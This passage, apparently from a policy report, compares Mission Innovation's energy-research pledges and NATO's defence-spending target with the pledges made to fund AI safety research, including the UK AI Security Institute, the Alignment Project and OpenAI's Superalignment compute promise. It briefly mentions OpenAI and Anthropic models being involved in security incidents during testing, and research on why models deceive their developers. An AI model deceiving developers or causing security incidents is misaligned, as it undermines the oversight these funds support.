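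The hydrogen mission shows how the goals changed in practice. It counts hydrogen made with renewable energy, and hydrogen made from fossil fuels if the plant captures and stores the carbon dioxide. In 2021 the governments leading the mission promised to "deliver" 100 hydrogen valleys, which are projects that link production, storage and use. In a July 2023 release, Mission Innovation reported that the mission was more than 80 percent of the way to "identifying" 100 projects by 2024 that could be carried out by 2030. Identifying a project is much easier than building one, and the list can include projects that governments and companies would have started anyway. The release did not cover progress on the price of hydrogen, the other half of the goal.

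The Technical Advisory Group later noted that the mission was redefining its goal and working out new indicators. According to Mission Innovation, the advisers also wanted all the missions to think through how their activities would lead to their intended outcomes, and reported problems with resources. Meanwhile, the IEA writes in *The State of Energy Innovation 2026* (2026) that delays and cancellations have lowered expectations for low-emissions hydrogen this decade.

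The power mission reported identifying 80 current and planned pilot projects using up to 80 percent variable renewable energy. Advisers can check a list of pilots against a mission's goal more easily than they can check a ministry's total budget, but the list does not show which pilots exist because of the mission.

### Money for joint projects

The missions have no large common fund. Governments pay for their own researchers, and some contribute to joint calls, in which funding agencies from several countries invite proposals together and each usually pays for the teams from its own country. Most of these calls now run through two European programmes, the Clean Energy Transition Partnership and the Driving Urban Transitions (DUT) Partnership, which signed a letter of intent with Mission Innovation in November 2025, according to the DUT Partnership (2025).

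According to the DUT Partnership (2026), joint calls have provided more than €500 million for over 150 projects since 2019, two years before the missions began. That is roughly €80 million a year, less than 0.2 percent of the world's public spending on energy research. Mission Innovation claimed $1.6 billion for 157 international collaborations in its first phase. It probably defined collaborations more broadly, but the figures don't show that joint funding grew after 2021.

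According to Mission Innovation, participants at the 2024 ministerial meeting recommended replacing one-year joint calls with five-year ones. A laboratory will struggle to hire a team for a long project if its funders make a new funding decision each year.

### Spending since 2021

Mission Innovation announced in 2023 that members had raised their spending in "priority areas" by $0.75 billion, or 7 percent, between 2021 and 2022, to $10.6 billion. The IEA did the analysis, which makes the figure more consistent than the figures members reported themselves in the first phase. But it covers less than half of their spending on clean-energy research. In Atkinson's table, 14 members with figures for both years spent $24.3 billion on such research in 2022.

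Spending by those 14 members rose by 8.5 percent from 2021 to 2022, after adjusting for inflation. The increase came entirely from France, while spending by the other 13 fell by 1.6 percent. The table uses Atkinson's figures to compare spending growth before and after the doubling target expired.

| Members with figures for 2015, 2020, 2021 and 2022 | Growth a year, 2015–2020 | Growth a year, 2020–2022 |
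|---|---|---|
| All 14 | 5.2% | 6.6% |
| The 13 without France | 5.6% | 1.0% |

France had announced its recovery plan and hydrogen strategy in 2020, before members agreed on the second phase. In the rest of the group, growth almost stopped after the target ended. The end of the target may have contributed, but high inflation in 2022 also reduced what fixed budgets could buy, and the American figures probably exclude most of the money from the new laws of 2021 and 2022. Two years are too few to establish a trend.

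Spain's spending rose almost eightfold in 2021, from $149 million to $1,157 million. The country joined after 23 members approved the new agreement in May of that year, so membership is unlikely to have caused the increase.

A collective funding figure returned in September 2022, when ministers met in Pittsburgh. Mission Innovation's *MI newsletter* describes 24 governments contributing $90 billion to more than 200 demonstration projects. According to Atkinson, members only recognised an IEA estimate that demonstrations needed at least $90 billion of public money by 2026. Neither account gives any country's share, so nobody could hold a particular government to the sum.

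#### The worldwide figures

The IEA's newest data show faster growth than Atkinson's, with public spending on energy research worldwide rising by an average of 10 percent a year for seven years, up to a peak in 2023. Spending nearly doubled (1.1⁷ ≈ 1.95), but over seven years instead of five. The total also includes fossil fuels and a large amount of research by Chinese state-owned companies.

The size of the peak depends on how the IEA counts European Union money. A revision raised the EU's total for 2023 from $2.9 billion to $9.2 billion, mostly because the IEA now includes large awards from the EU's Innovation Fund. Some of these awards pay for factories making early commercial products, or for hydrogen that companies have yet to produce. The $6.3 billion revision is larger than the yearly increase that Mission Innovation claimed for its first phase. If the peak was just under $60 billion,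 leaving out the revision would reduce the seven-year growth from about 95 percent to about 75 percent.

Spending fell in 2024, and the IEA estimates it fell another 2 percent in 2025, to $55 billion. The agency attributes the decline to the EU's unusually large awards in 2023 and to cuts in the American budget, and thinks both effects could be temporary. In 2024, 78 percent of the money went to low-emissions technologies. Europe now spends 0.08 percent of GDP on energy research, and the agency puts China at around 0.07 percent. By May 2026, China led the world in public funding, according to an IEA investment presentation (2026).

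Replacing the doubling target with joint projects therefore seems to have changed how officials work together more than how much their governments spend. The missions gave ministries common goals and new partners, but the largest budget increases came from national and EU programmes with their own purposes. Any effect is also harder to find because members no longer have to publish a yearly figure against a baseline.

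### Proposals to reform the group

Atkinson wants Mission Innovation to exclude any government that refuses two conditions. Members would have to report accurate and timely data, and raise clean-energy research spending at least twice as fast as GDP until that spending reached 0.1 percent of GDP.

The second condition is easy to check but works slowly. If the American economy grew by 2 percent a year and research spending by 4 percent, spending would take about 42 years to rise from its 2022 level of 0.044 percent of GDP to 0.1 percent. The condition would require no increase in a year without economic growth.

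Enforcing the conditions would also have removed many of the group's members. Five, including China and India, supplied no data that Atkinson could use, and Brazil and Italy had supplied none since 2020. Of the 14 members with figures for 2022, seven were spending a smaller share of GDP than in 2020, including the United States, Japan and even Britain, which had earlier doubled its spending. A threat of expulsion works if governments value membership, but Mission Innovation has little money to withhold from those it expels. The reporting condition is the more promising of the two, because a government can meet it without persuading its finance ministry to spend more.

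Another approach would keep every member and protect the joint work. Trade and investment restrictions between the United States, Europe and China make shared research harder, and a new government can withdraw from a project that its predecessor joined. Collaborations that include organisations besides ministries may need their own governance structures to shield them from protectionist politics at home. Such structures could help projects survive a change of government, but they would do little for national research budgets. Ministries would also still have to agree on who may use the results, which is hardest for technologies in which their industries compete.

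### Mission Innovation in 2026

In January 2026 Mission Innovation's 24 members were the European Commission and 23 countries, including the United States. Indonesia and Mexico, both founders, are no longer listed. That month the IEA announced that it would host the Secretariat at its Paris headquarters. The Secretariat will be alongside the staff who compile the main independent data on energy research, although the IEA still has to estimate Chinese spending. From 2026 the IEA is also using a new classification that separates carbon capture from fossil fuels, which should make it easier to see what a government means by clean coal.

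In its announcement, the IEA describes the group's goal as making "advanced energy technologies" affordable, whereas members wrote "clean energy" in 2021. The new phrase may make it easier for the Trump administration to stay in the group.

The United States' current involvement is less clear. Mission Innovation's *Ministers* page lists Energy Secretary Chris Wright, but this is weak evidence because the page also lists European commissioners who left office in 2024. Mission Innovation's *MI-10* page gives the date and place of the tenth ministerial meeting as 25–27 August 2025 in Busan, South Korea. Wright's deputy, James Danly, was in the city that week, but Asia Business Daily's *Korea and U.S. Hold "Nuclear Cooperation Deputy Ministerial Meeting"* reports that he had come for a separate meeting of Asia-Pacific energy ministers. Two years earlier, an American official had chaired Mission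 Innovation's steering committee.

Some of the missions are still working. The carbon removal mission helped run a conference in Norway in April 2026, according to the Clean Energy Ministerial's *Clean Energy Quarterly* (2026). The Ministerial, a sister group that usually meets alongside Mission Innovation, planned its own 2026 meeting for October in Riyadh. The IEA (2026) has announced that it and Germany will host both groups in Paris in 2027. In 2021 members promised to review their progress after five years and recommend a way forward. That review was due on 31 May 2026.

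## Money pledged so far for AI safety research

Governments have signed several joint statements on AI safety but have attached little money to them. A network of national AI safety institutes announced about $11 million for research in November 2024, and a fund led by Britain had raised £27 million by February 2026. Britain's AI Security Institute has its own budget of £60 million to £66 million a year. OpenAI promised to devote a fifth of the computing power it then had to alignment research, which aims to make AI systems do what people intend. People familiar with the team it set up say the team never got close to that amount.

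### Joint statements without a sum

On 9 November 2026 the leaders of nine governments and nine companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The Dutch government's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI among the signatories, but not the United States or China. Seven of the nine governments (the United Kingdom, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands and Norway) have been members of Mission Innovation.

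The Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) describes the agreement as "a structured framework for cooperation". The signers promise to develop common methods for evaluating advanced models, to clarify who is responsible for harm and to warn one another about serious incidents. They promise no money for research. The closest commitment is that developers will work on a governance structure with "adequate resources", and each company can decide what is adequate. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that CeSIA, a French safety group, complained that the call lacks teeth.

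The Paris Call is stricter about reporting than Mission Innovation was. Its signers agreed to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standardised format, while Mission Innovation let each member choose what its yearly spending figure covered. But the Paris Call's format is for test results, so it won't show how much anyone spends.

In Paris that same week, OpenAI signed a separate charter on children and AI and committed $2 million to a research network that will develop ways to measure AI's effects on children, according to OpenAI's *Supporting research on AI and children's safety*. Whether this counts as AI safety research depends on the definition, because the network will study harm from AI but not how to keep advanced systems under control.

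The earlier summit texts, the Bletchley Declaration of 2023 and the Seoul Statement of Intent of 2024, promised no sums for research either.

### The network's $11 million

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes first met in San Francisco in November 2024, with ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. A fact sheet from NIST (2024), the American standards agency, reports that government agencies and philanthropies had "committed a total of more than $11 million". The table lists the contributions.

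| Funder | Amount | Period | Stated purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| USAID, the American aid agency | $3.8m | Fiscal 2025 | Safe AI in partner countries, including some research on synthetic content |
| Knight Foundation | $3m | Not stated | Scholarship in line with the network's research agenda |
| South Korea | $1.8m a year | Four years | Detecting and reducing the risks of synthetic content |
| Australia | $1.42m a year | No end date | Identifying and reducing the risks of synthetic content |
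| AI Safety Fund, backed by AI developers and philanthropies | $1m | Not stated | Safeguards in AI models and systems |
| Omidyar Network | $0.25m | 2025 | Support for the research agenda |

These amounts add up to $11.27 million if South Korea and Australia are counted for one year each, or $16.67 million if all four years of the Korean money are included. Yearly and cumulative sums are easy to confuse here, as they are in Mission Innovation's closing figures. The headline figure is lower than the sum promised because it adds one year of some contributions to the full amount of others.

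In another respect, the headline total is too high, because the American contribution, the largest, also covered training and the use of AI in poorer countries. NIST does not say how much was for research. The US government also closed USAID in mid-2025, before the fiscal year in question ended, so the agency may never have spent much of the money. Without the American contribution, the first-year total is about $7.5 million, more than half of it from foundations and the AI Safety Fund.

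Only three of the ten members stated an amount. The announcement gives no baseline for any of them, so it is hard to tell which money was new. South Korea "will commit" its contribution, which suggests a new programme. Australia "is investing" its share each year, which could refer to research its national science agency was already doing.

The money was also for a narrow subject, synthetic content, which means text, images, sound and video made by AI. The research covers ways to label this material and to stop models from producing child sexual abuse images or helping with fraud. It has little to do with whether people can control more capable systems. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes had agreed on AI safety research in general as one of its four priorities, but announced no sum for it. Its *Research Agenda on Risks from Synthetic Content* is meant to encourage funding,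 and members use it only as a reference when they plan their work. The Paris Call gives the network, since renamed, a part in making evaluations comparable, but no budget for doing so.

### The Alignment Project

Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI models and studies their risks, launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 with over £15 million. The White House had called for similar funding a week earlier, according to Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project*. The project is the closest thing to an international fund for alignment research. Its backers include philanthropies, public bodies from Britain, Canada and Australia, and companies such as Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI.

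The UK AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* defines alignment research as work on how to build AI that follows human intent, avoids harmful side effects and stays under human oversight and control. Grants typically run from £50,000 to £1 million, according to the UK government's official listing for applicants, *The Alignment Project*.

Even under this definition, some projects are hard to classify. One of the funded projects, at Stanford, studies a training method whose results should be easier to predict. The researchers will also test whether a change to the model's design can speed up training and improve performance. Predictable training could make AI safer, and faster training makes it more capable, so the project could plausibly be budgeted as either safety or capabilities research. Mission Innovation's members faced a similar question about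 China's research on efficient coal plants.

At the AI Impact Summit in India in February 2026, the British government announced new partners and another £12 million, which brought the total to £27 million. OpenAI provided £5.6 million, about a fifth of the total, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*. That release names more than a dozen other backers but not their amounts, so it does not show how much of the fund is public money. CIFAR, the research organisation that handles Canada's share, promised up to $1 million, reserved for Canadian research. Two of the four Canadian researchers who won funding work with the Alberta institute Amii (2026). Canada was mainly paying for its own scientists, as partner countries did in most of Mission Innovation's joint calls.

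Some of the support comes as cloud credits or investment rather than grants. CIFAR lists up to £5 million in Amazon cloud credits on top of the original £15 million, and private funders may invest in companies that sell alignment products. Credits help university researchers who cannot afford large experiments, but they probably cost Amazon less than their face value. Investors expect their money back, so venture capital should not be counted as grants.

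Of all the money pledged for AI safety research, this funding has the clearest result. The institute received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries, shortlisted 101 and funded 60. If the whole £27 million went to those 60, they received an average of £450,000 each. About one application in thirteen succeeded. This does not prove that the rejected applications were good, but reviewers had thought 41 of them worth a full application.

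The UK AI Security Institute kept the promise for which it had already raised the money, but changed its plans for the next round. In February 2026 the institute and the government both said that a second round would open that summer. By August the institute was telling researchers on the fund's website, *The Alignment Project*, that applications were closed and that a similar programme was "unlikely" in 2026. It still expected to offer other academic grants.

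### Britain's institute and its budget

The institute's own funding looks much more like the budgets behind Mission Innovation, because a finance ministry has approved it for several years. The Treasury gave it £240 million in the Spending Review of June 2025, according to Civil Service World's *Spending Review*. Research plans from its parent department, DSIT, show £66 million for 2025–26 and £60 million, or 9 percent less, for each of the next four years. If prices rise 2 percent a year, its budget would buy 16 percent less in 2029–30 than in 2025–26.

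In October 2026, after OpenAI and Anthropic models had been involved in security incidents during testing, the government announced an additional £120 million for the institute, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. If all of it falls within the four years to March 2030, the allocation for that period rises by half, to £360 million. That would average £90 million a year, 36 percent more than in 2025–26. If the new money is spread over only the last three years, the budget in each of those years would be £100 million, still less than double the 2025–26 figure.

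Not all of this is research in the ordinary sense. The institute tests models before companies release them, advises ministers, builds computing infrastructure and makes grants. Its smaller schemes include a £5 million fund for security research, described in Government Technology's *New Challenge Fund launched for AI security research*. The UK AI Safety Institute's *Systemic AI Safety Fast Grants*, published under the institute's earlier name, planned about 20 exploratory grants. At least some of the money for these schemes probably comes out of the same yearly budget, so adding the grants to the £66 million risks counting them twice. The institute also has priority access to public supercomputers worth more than £1.5 billion, which does not appear in its budget.

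How much of the October package counts towards the total depends heavily on the definition of AI safety research. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) presents the package partly as a way to keep the country safe from threats. According to EconoTimes' *UK Directs £415 Million in Listed AI Funding to Security Programs* (2026), the individual items come to £621 million, of which £415 million is for four security programmes. The cyber items include £70 million for a centre that deals with software vulnerabilities and £60 million for a "National Cyber Shield". A further £100 million will set up a laboratory for AI and biosecurity, to which OpenAI and Anthropic will contribute up to £200 million "in resources", which may not all be money.

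A government that wanted to report a high figure for AI safety could include all of this, while one that counted only alignment research would report a few tens of millions of pounds. The cyber and biosecurity programmes protect people from misuse of AI, a serious danger, but most would not help anyone understand why a model deceives its developers.

### OpenAI's fifth of its computing power

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. OpenAI's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, and its head of alignment, Jan Leike, led the team. In *Introducing Superalignment*, OpenAI promised the work "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". Compute means the specialised chips on which companies train and run AI, and it often limits how ambitious an experiment can be.

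OpenAI promised the researchers 20 percent of the computing power it had secured by July 2023, but it did not publish the size of that total or say how much they would get each year. One person familiar with the team told Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, that nobody had ever explained whether the promise meant 20 percent every year, 5 percent every year, or very little for three years and most of it in the fourth.

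These readings differ widely once a company grows. The table assumes, for illustration, that OpenAI's computing power doubled each year. The yearly columns show the share of the company's computing power at the time. The last column shows the four-year total as a multiple of one year's use of the computing power it had in July 2023.

| Reading of the promise | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Total |
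|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% of the 2023 amount every year | 20% | 10% | 5% | 2.5% | 0.8 |
| 5% of the 2023 amount every year | 5% | 2.5% | 1.3% | 0.6% | 0.2 |
| 1% of the 2023 amount for three years, then 17% | 1% | 0.5% | 0.3% | 2.1% | 0.2 |
| 20% of all computing power every year | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 3.0 |

The promise covers only computing power secured "to date". Many readers probably misread it as promising the amount in the last row, which is 15 times the amount in the second.

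#### What the team received

OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024, less than a year after announcing it, when Sutskever and Leike had both resigned. About half a dozen people familiar with the team's work told Kahn that it never received anything close to 20 percent. OpenAI set its computing budgets every quarter and researchers could ask for more in between, but these sources said that the company's leaders routinely refused the team's requests. Most said that the shortage of computing power got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to remove the chief executive, Sam Altman, and then lost his influence, but one said that the team had been short from the start. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions.

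Leike wrote publicly that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". Saunders (2024), a former employee, told the US Senate that the team's leaders and many key researchers had resigned after struggling to get the resources they needed. The team had received around 1 to 2 percent, on the oldest hardware, according to Tech Brew's summary of an April 2026 New Yorker investigation.

Most of Kahn's sources were anonymous, and some of the named critics had left in protest, but the accounts come from several people over two years and agree on the main point. Read strictly, OpenAI had not yet broken its promise even if it had supplied only 1 or 2 percent, because it could still have supplied the rest before July 2027, but the team's researchers could not plan experiments around that possibility.

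#### The company's reply

In a 2024 letter published by the Office of Senator Schatz, a group of US senators asked OpenAI whether it would honour the promise. If so, they asked what steps it would take, and if not, what percentage of its computing resources it was dedicating to safety research. OpenAI replied that it was still upholding the commitment, which it said had always covered safety work across the company and not just one team. Altman repeated this in a post quoted by NDTV, describing a commitment of "at least 20% of the computing resources" without mentioning that the promise covered only resources the company had secured by July 2023.

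The original announcement partly supports the reply. In it, OpenAI promised the computing power to a problem, not to the Superalignment team, and said that many teams would contribute. But the problem was aligning superintelligent systems, and OpenAI described this work as additional to its existing efforts to make current products such as ChatGPT safer. If those efforts also count, the company could meet much of its target with work it was already doing, much as a wider count raised France's reported spending.

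At OpenAI, as in the United States under Mission Innovation, the people responsible for the goal also did not control the budget. Sutskever and Leike had a public promise, but other executives decided each quarter how to allocate the chips. The American case was easier to follow because Congress publishes its appropriations, whereas outsiders know about OpenAI's allocations almost entirely from people who left or spoke anonymously.

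### Proposals for a fixed share

In *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2024), Bengio, Hinton and colleagues called on large technology companies and public funders to devote at least a third of their AI research budgets to safety and ethical use. Like the fixed share of GDP proposed by the Global Apollo Programme, this target would require the largest increases from those who now spend the smallest share, unlike a promise to double. It would also keep pace with a fast-growing industry, which a fixed sum would not.

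In Britain, the institute's £240 million made up 12 percent of the £2 billion for the government's AI plan. A third would have been about £670 million. This comparison is rough, because much of the £2 billion is for computers and support to companies, and some safety research takes place outside the institute.

Safety's share of AI research spending can also rise without any new safety research. A funder that spends 12 on safety and 88 on other AI research can raise safety's share to a third by increasing the 12 to 44 or by cutting the 88 to 24. People who think AI is advancing too fast might welcome the cut, even though it would give safety researchers no more money.

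The proposal also doesn't define safety research, which is the hardest term to define. Companies train models to follow instructions and refuse dangerous requests, which makes the models safer and also easier to sell. If all such training counts, some developers might already be near a third. If only research on controlling future systems counts, they are probably far below it. According to Tech Brew, Altman told the New Yorker that OpenAI would keep running "safety projects, or at least safety-adjacent projects". A company that counts both could report almost any share.

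The network's announcement, the Alignment Project's two releases of February 2026 and the Paris Call don't mention Mission Innovation, and none of them sets a target for how fast spending should grow.

### How much the identifiable money comes to

A full estimate of spending on AI safety research would require companies, governments and philanthropies to report figures using the same definition. The public sources described above allow only a minimum estimate. For 2025–26, the British institute's £66 million is worth about $89 million at the October 2026 exchange rate. The South Korean and Australian contributions add $3 million. Counting the whole Alignment Project in that year adds $36 million, but that overstates the amount because some of the money is private, part of it may come from the institute's own budget, and researchers will spend it over a longer period.

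The result is about $90 million to $130 million. It leaves out the other national institutes, ordinary university grants, most philanthropy and research inside AI companies. Company research may well be the largest part of the full total, and it is the hardest to measure because the same staff and chips often serve both safety and product development.

Mission Innovation's combined baseline was more than a hundred times as large as the identifiable public funding for AI safety research, and Norway's grant for a single wind farm exceeded that funding. Doubling public money for AI safety research would therefore be cheap by comparison. But because the total is so small, opening one institute or reclassifying one cybersecurity programme could make spending appear to double.

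## How a pledge to fund AI safety research could be written

Mission Innovation's record suggests that governments pledging money for AI safety research should agree on a definition and a baseline before they sign, name the budget that will pay, and let an outside body count the spending. These steps make a pledge slower to negotiate or harder to sign, and they may not be enough. NATO already had a common definition of defence spending, and outside counting, when its members agreed in 2014 to aim for 2 percent of GDP. By 2021, the year before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, only six of 29 had met that target.

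### What counts as AI safety research

Japan and Finland each declared a small part of their energy research as the baseline, and Finland's declared part grew while its total energy research budget shrank. The same could happen with AI safety. Suppose a government spends 20 million a year on grants for alignment research and 180 million on wider work to make AI systems secure and reliable.

Suppose a government spends 200 million a year on AI safety research, including 20 million on alignment. A pledge to double only alignment funding would add 20 million a year and raise the whole budget by 10 percent. The government could meet that pledge with no new money by reclassifying 20 million of reliability research as alignment, since a project on why a model ignores its instructions could go under either heading. A pledge to double the whole budget would add 200 million a year, but the government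 could spend all of that on security and leave alignment at 20 million.

| What the government does (invented figures, millions a year) | Alignment | Wider work | Total | New money | Doubles alignment? | Doubles the total? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 20 | 180 | 200 | | | |
| Adds money to alignment only | 40 | 180 | 220 | 20 | Yes | No |
| Moves 20 million between labels | 40 | 160 | 200 | 0 | Yes | No |
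| Adds money to wider work only | 20 | 380 | 400 | 200 | No | Yes |
| Doubles both | 40 | 360 | 400 | 200 | Yes | Yes |

A pledge could require alignment spending to double and total spending to rise by at least the same amount. The total in the example would then have to reach 220 million, so a ministry that only relabelled spending would fail, as Finland would have. A ministry could still pass by moving another 20 million of ordinary cybersecurity spending into the wider category. To prevent that, members would have to recalculate the baseline whenever they changed what they count, which France did not do when it began counting basic research.

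The stricter rule would add paperwork, because officials would have to sort every project by purpose, including old ones whose records may not show it. It would also be less flexible, since a definition agreed in 2026 may leave out problems that researchers discover in 2028.

### The starting year

Canada used as its baseline the year before an increase that its previous government had budgeted for, and the Netherlands used an average of years before most of its committed money arrived. Governments could find a convenient baseline even more easily for AI safety, because public funding for it is so new. If a country's baseline were an average that included years before its AI safety institute opened, it would be close to zero, and the government could double it just by keeping the institute open.

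A stricter pledge would use as its baseline the money each government spent in the last full financial year before negotiations began. Because that year would already be over, governments couldn't keep their baseline low by postponing increases. But the rule would be unfair to governments that raised spending early, since they would have to double a larger sum. Britain, for example, would find it much easier to double its institute's budget from a year before the £120 million it announced in October 2026 than from a year after.

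### A multiple, a share of GDP or a share of AI spending

Hannon objected that doubling energy budgets demanded the most from the countries already spending the most. Doubling AI safety budgets has a further problem, because some governments have no identifiable budget, so the pledge would require nothing of them.

Setting the pledge as a share of GDP avoids both problems. Figures from NATO (2025) imply a British GDP of about £2.9 trillion, so the AI Security Institute's £66 million comes to roughly £23 for every million pounds of GDP. At the same rate, Germany would spend about $108 million a year, France $73 million and Canada $49 million. But governments would have to argue openly about who was behind, which Mission Innovation's founders avoided by promising to double their own spending.

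The share also changes when GDP does. In 2020 NATO's European members and Canada raised defence spending by 4.8 percent after inflation, but it rose by 12 percent as a share of GDP because the pandemic had shrunk their economies.

The third option is a share of AI spending, such as the one-third of research budgets that Bengio, Hinton and colleagues proposed. Members would then have to agree on what counts as AI research as well as safety. A share of GDP would be easier to check, because statisticians already measure GDP and members would only have to agree on the safety figure.

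### NATO's 2 percent guideline

NATO members adopted their defence spending guideline in Wales in September 2014, months after Russia annexed Crimea. Those spending less than 2 percent of GDP agreed to stop cutting their defence budgets and to "aim to move toward" 2 percent within a decade. Like Mission Innovation's "seek to double", this wording committed them only to try, and they faced no penalty for failing. But defence ministries report their spending to NATO using one agreed definition, and NATO publishes the results every year.

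The table is based on those results but leaves out Iceland, which has no armed forces. The figures for 2024 and 2025 are estimates, except the 2025 count of allies, which comes from revised data in *Defence Spending* (2026) by ICDS, an Estonian think tank.

| Year | Defence spending of European allies and Canada, share of GDP | Allies at 2% or more, including the United States |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 1.40% | 3 of 27 |
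| 2015 | 1.40% | 4 of 27 |
| 2016 | 1.41% | 4 of 27 |
| 2017 | 1.45% | 3 of 28 |
| 2018 | 1.48% | 5 of 28 |
| 2019 | 1.51% | 6 of 28 |
| 2020 | 1.69% | 8 of 29 |
| 2021 | 1.63% | 6 of 29 |
| 2022 | 1.63% | 7 of 29 |
| 2023 | 1.74% | 10 of 30 |
| 2024 (target year) | 1.99% | 18 of 31 |
| 2025 | 2.27% | 28 of 31 |

Well over half of the allies met the target on time, though most of them met it only after the invasion. This was still a better result than Mission Innovation's, even by Mission Innovation's own count.

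#### How much the war explains

Defense spending by European allies and Canada grew by 33 percent after inflation between 2014 and 2022, and by 54 percent between 2022 and 2025, according to CSIS's *What Does NATO Defense Spending Look Like Heading into the Ankara Summit?* (2026). That is about 3.6 percent a year before Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine and 15.5 percent a year after it.

Even before 2022, geography affected how much NATO members raised their defence spending. Between 2014 and 2021, Latvia went from 0.97 to 2.16 percent of GDP and Lithuania from 0.88 to 1.95. Spain and Belgium started from similar levels and barely passed 1 percent, although they had made the same pledge and NATO counted their spending in the same way.

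NATO's 2014 pledge on defence spending probably had some effect of its own. *Does a Change of Government Influence Compliance with International Agreements?* (Blum and Potrafke, 2019) covers 27 allies from 2010 to 2018. Before the summit, their defence spending had been shrinking relative to GDP by an average of 3.8 percent a year. Afterwards, the growth rate rose by 9.8 percentage points in countries that spent less than 2 percent of GDP on defence and had no change of government. Much of that rise came from countries ending their cuts. The average also gives small countries the same weight as large ones, which helps explain why the allies' combined spending hardly moved as a share of GDP. The study controls for a border with Russia, but the annexation of Crimea probably alarmed other allies too, so some of the 9.8-point rise may be a response to Russia rather than to the pledge.

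Budgets took time to follow. The European Leadership Network found that six of 14 allies it examined planned to cut defence spending in 2015, the first year after the summit. By NATO's later figures, three of the six (Britain, Italy and Bulgaria) did cut spending, after adjusting for inflation.

#### How much American pressure explains

*Transatlantic Shakedown* (Becker, Kreps and colleagues, 2024) compared American presidents' public criticism of allies with what those allies then spent. It concluded that the criticism was "at best ineffective" and might reduce contributions in the long run.

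Their study came out before the largest single jump. In 2025, with Donald Trump back in office, seven allies that had spent less than 1.6 percent of GDP on defense the year before (Belgium, Canada, Italy, Luxembourg, Portugal, Slovenia and Spain) all reported between 2.00 and 2.02 percent. None of them borders Russia, and the war in Ukraine was already in its fourth year, so American pressure explains the timing better than the war does. Fear of losing American protection may have persuaded governments that public criticism had not.

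Governments funding AI safety research don't risk losing an ally's protection, and they have not faced a shock like the invasion of Ukraine. Britain's extra £120 million did follow a smaller shock, security incidents involving AI models, which may have had some effect. The first seven years of NATO's spending pledge are probably a better guide than the last three to what a pledge with carefully counted spending can do without such pressure.

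An AI safety pledge could easily copy the NATO pledge's minimum for equipment spending. Allies agreed to spend at least 20 percent of their defence budgets on major equipment, and CSIS reports that the average share rose from 13 percent in 2014 to nearly 32 percent in 2025. A similar minimum for alignment research would stop a government from meeting a broad AI safety target by funding cybersecurity alone.

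### Who compiles the figures

Mission Innovation's Secretariat mostly compiled the figures members sent, but NATO staff can reject a member's figure. In its annual report for 2025, NATO announced that every ally had reported spending at least 2 percent of GDP on defence. According to Reuters' *Analysis-NATO defence push already strains Europe's budgets* (2026), officials then asked Czechia, Slovenia and Albania to review and resubmit their figures, and the revised data put all three below 2 percent.

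Czechia reported spending 2.01 percent of GDP on defence in 2025, but NATO recognised 1.85 percent, according to Radio Prague International's *Czechia set to miss NATO’s 2% defense spending target* (2026). The new prime minister, Andrej Babiš, publicised the lower number, which reflected badly on his predecessor, while former ministers insisted they had met the target. But NATO had also lowered his government's figure for 2026, from 2.06 percent to 1.78. At the July 2026 summit, he promised another 36 billion koruna for the following year, according to the Government of the Czech Republic's *Prime Minister Babiš at the NATO Summit* (2026). That is about a fifth of what Czechia reported spending in 2025. No outside count of Mission Innovation's figures led to anything comparable.

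Outside counting does not fully prevent relabelling. In September 2025 Canada moved its Coast Guard into the defence portfolio, although the service remains civilian and unarmed, according to the Government of Canada's *Integration of the Canadian Coast Guard* (2025). The government argued that the move would improve coastal surveillance, while opposition members of parliament asked whether the Coast Guard's budget should count towards the 2 percent target. According to a government memo quoted by the Western Standard, a Canadian news outlet, only part of the budget had counted before, and now all of it does. Canada reported 2.01 percent that year, so a small reclassification could have decided whether it met the target.

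Independent counts of spending can also disagree. Blum and Potrafke note that in data from SIPRI, a Stockholm research institute, Britain missed the 2 percent target in every year they studied and France met it in every year. NATO found the reverse for most of that period.

AI safety has no spending classification as established as NATO's or the IEA's. The national safety institutes know the subject best, but they would be counting their own budgets. A statistical body such as the OECD would be more independent but would need the institutes' help with the categories. Either way, members would have to pay for the work, wait for it before setting baselines, and accept that the body doing the counting might publicly contradict them.

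### Which budget pays

Canada wrote its clean-energy pledge into the 2017 budget and reported doubling its research funding. Italy listed €400 million in its plan but had secured at most €55 million. A strict AI safety pledge would require each government to name the budget line, the amount for each year and the body that approved it.

NATO's figures give some support to this. Its tables mark ten allies as having national laws or political agreements that call for spending at least 2 percent of GDP on defense. All ten reached 2 percent in 2024, compared with eight of the other 21. Half of the ten border Russia, and a parliament that passes such a law probably wants to spend the money anyway, so the laws cannot explain the whole difference. Czechia, one of the ten, fell short in 2025.

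A domestic commitment matters most when the government changes. Blum and Potrafke found that defence spending relative to GDP grew by an average of 6.1 percent a year in countries below the target with no change of government, but by only 0.9 percent after a large shift between left and right. The second group had only six countries. Mission Innovation's members showed no such pattern, perhaps because few of them had a shift that large.

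If the pledge required governments to have the money approved before signing, they would have to wait for their next budget. They would also pledge less, since a finance ministry will approve less than a leader would like to announce. Some governments would not be ready to join at all.

### What happens at review

In 2019 Mission Innovation declared its own members on track, which an outside reviewer probably would not have done. NATO's newer pledge, to spend 5 percent of GDP by 2035, requires annual plans that show a credible path to the target and sets a review for 2029 (NATO 2026). Similar annual plans would have revealed the gap in Italy's funding early.

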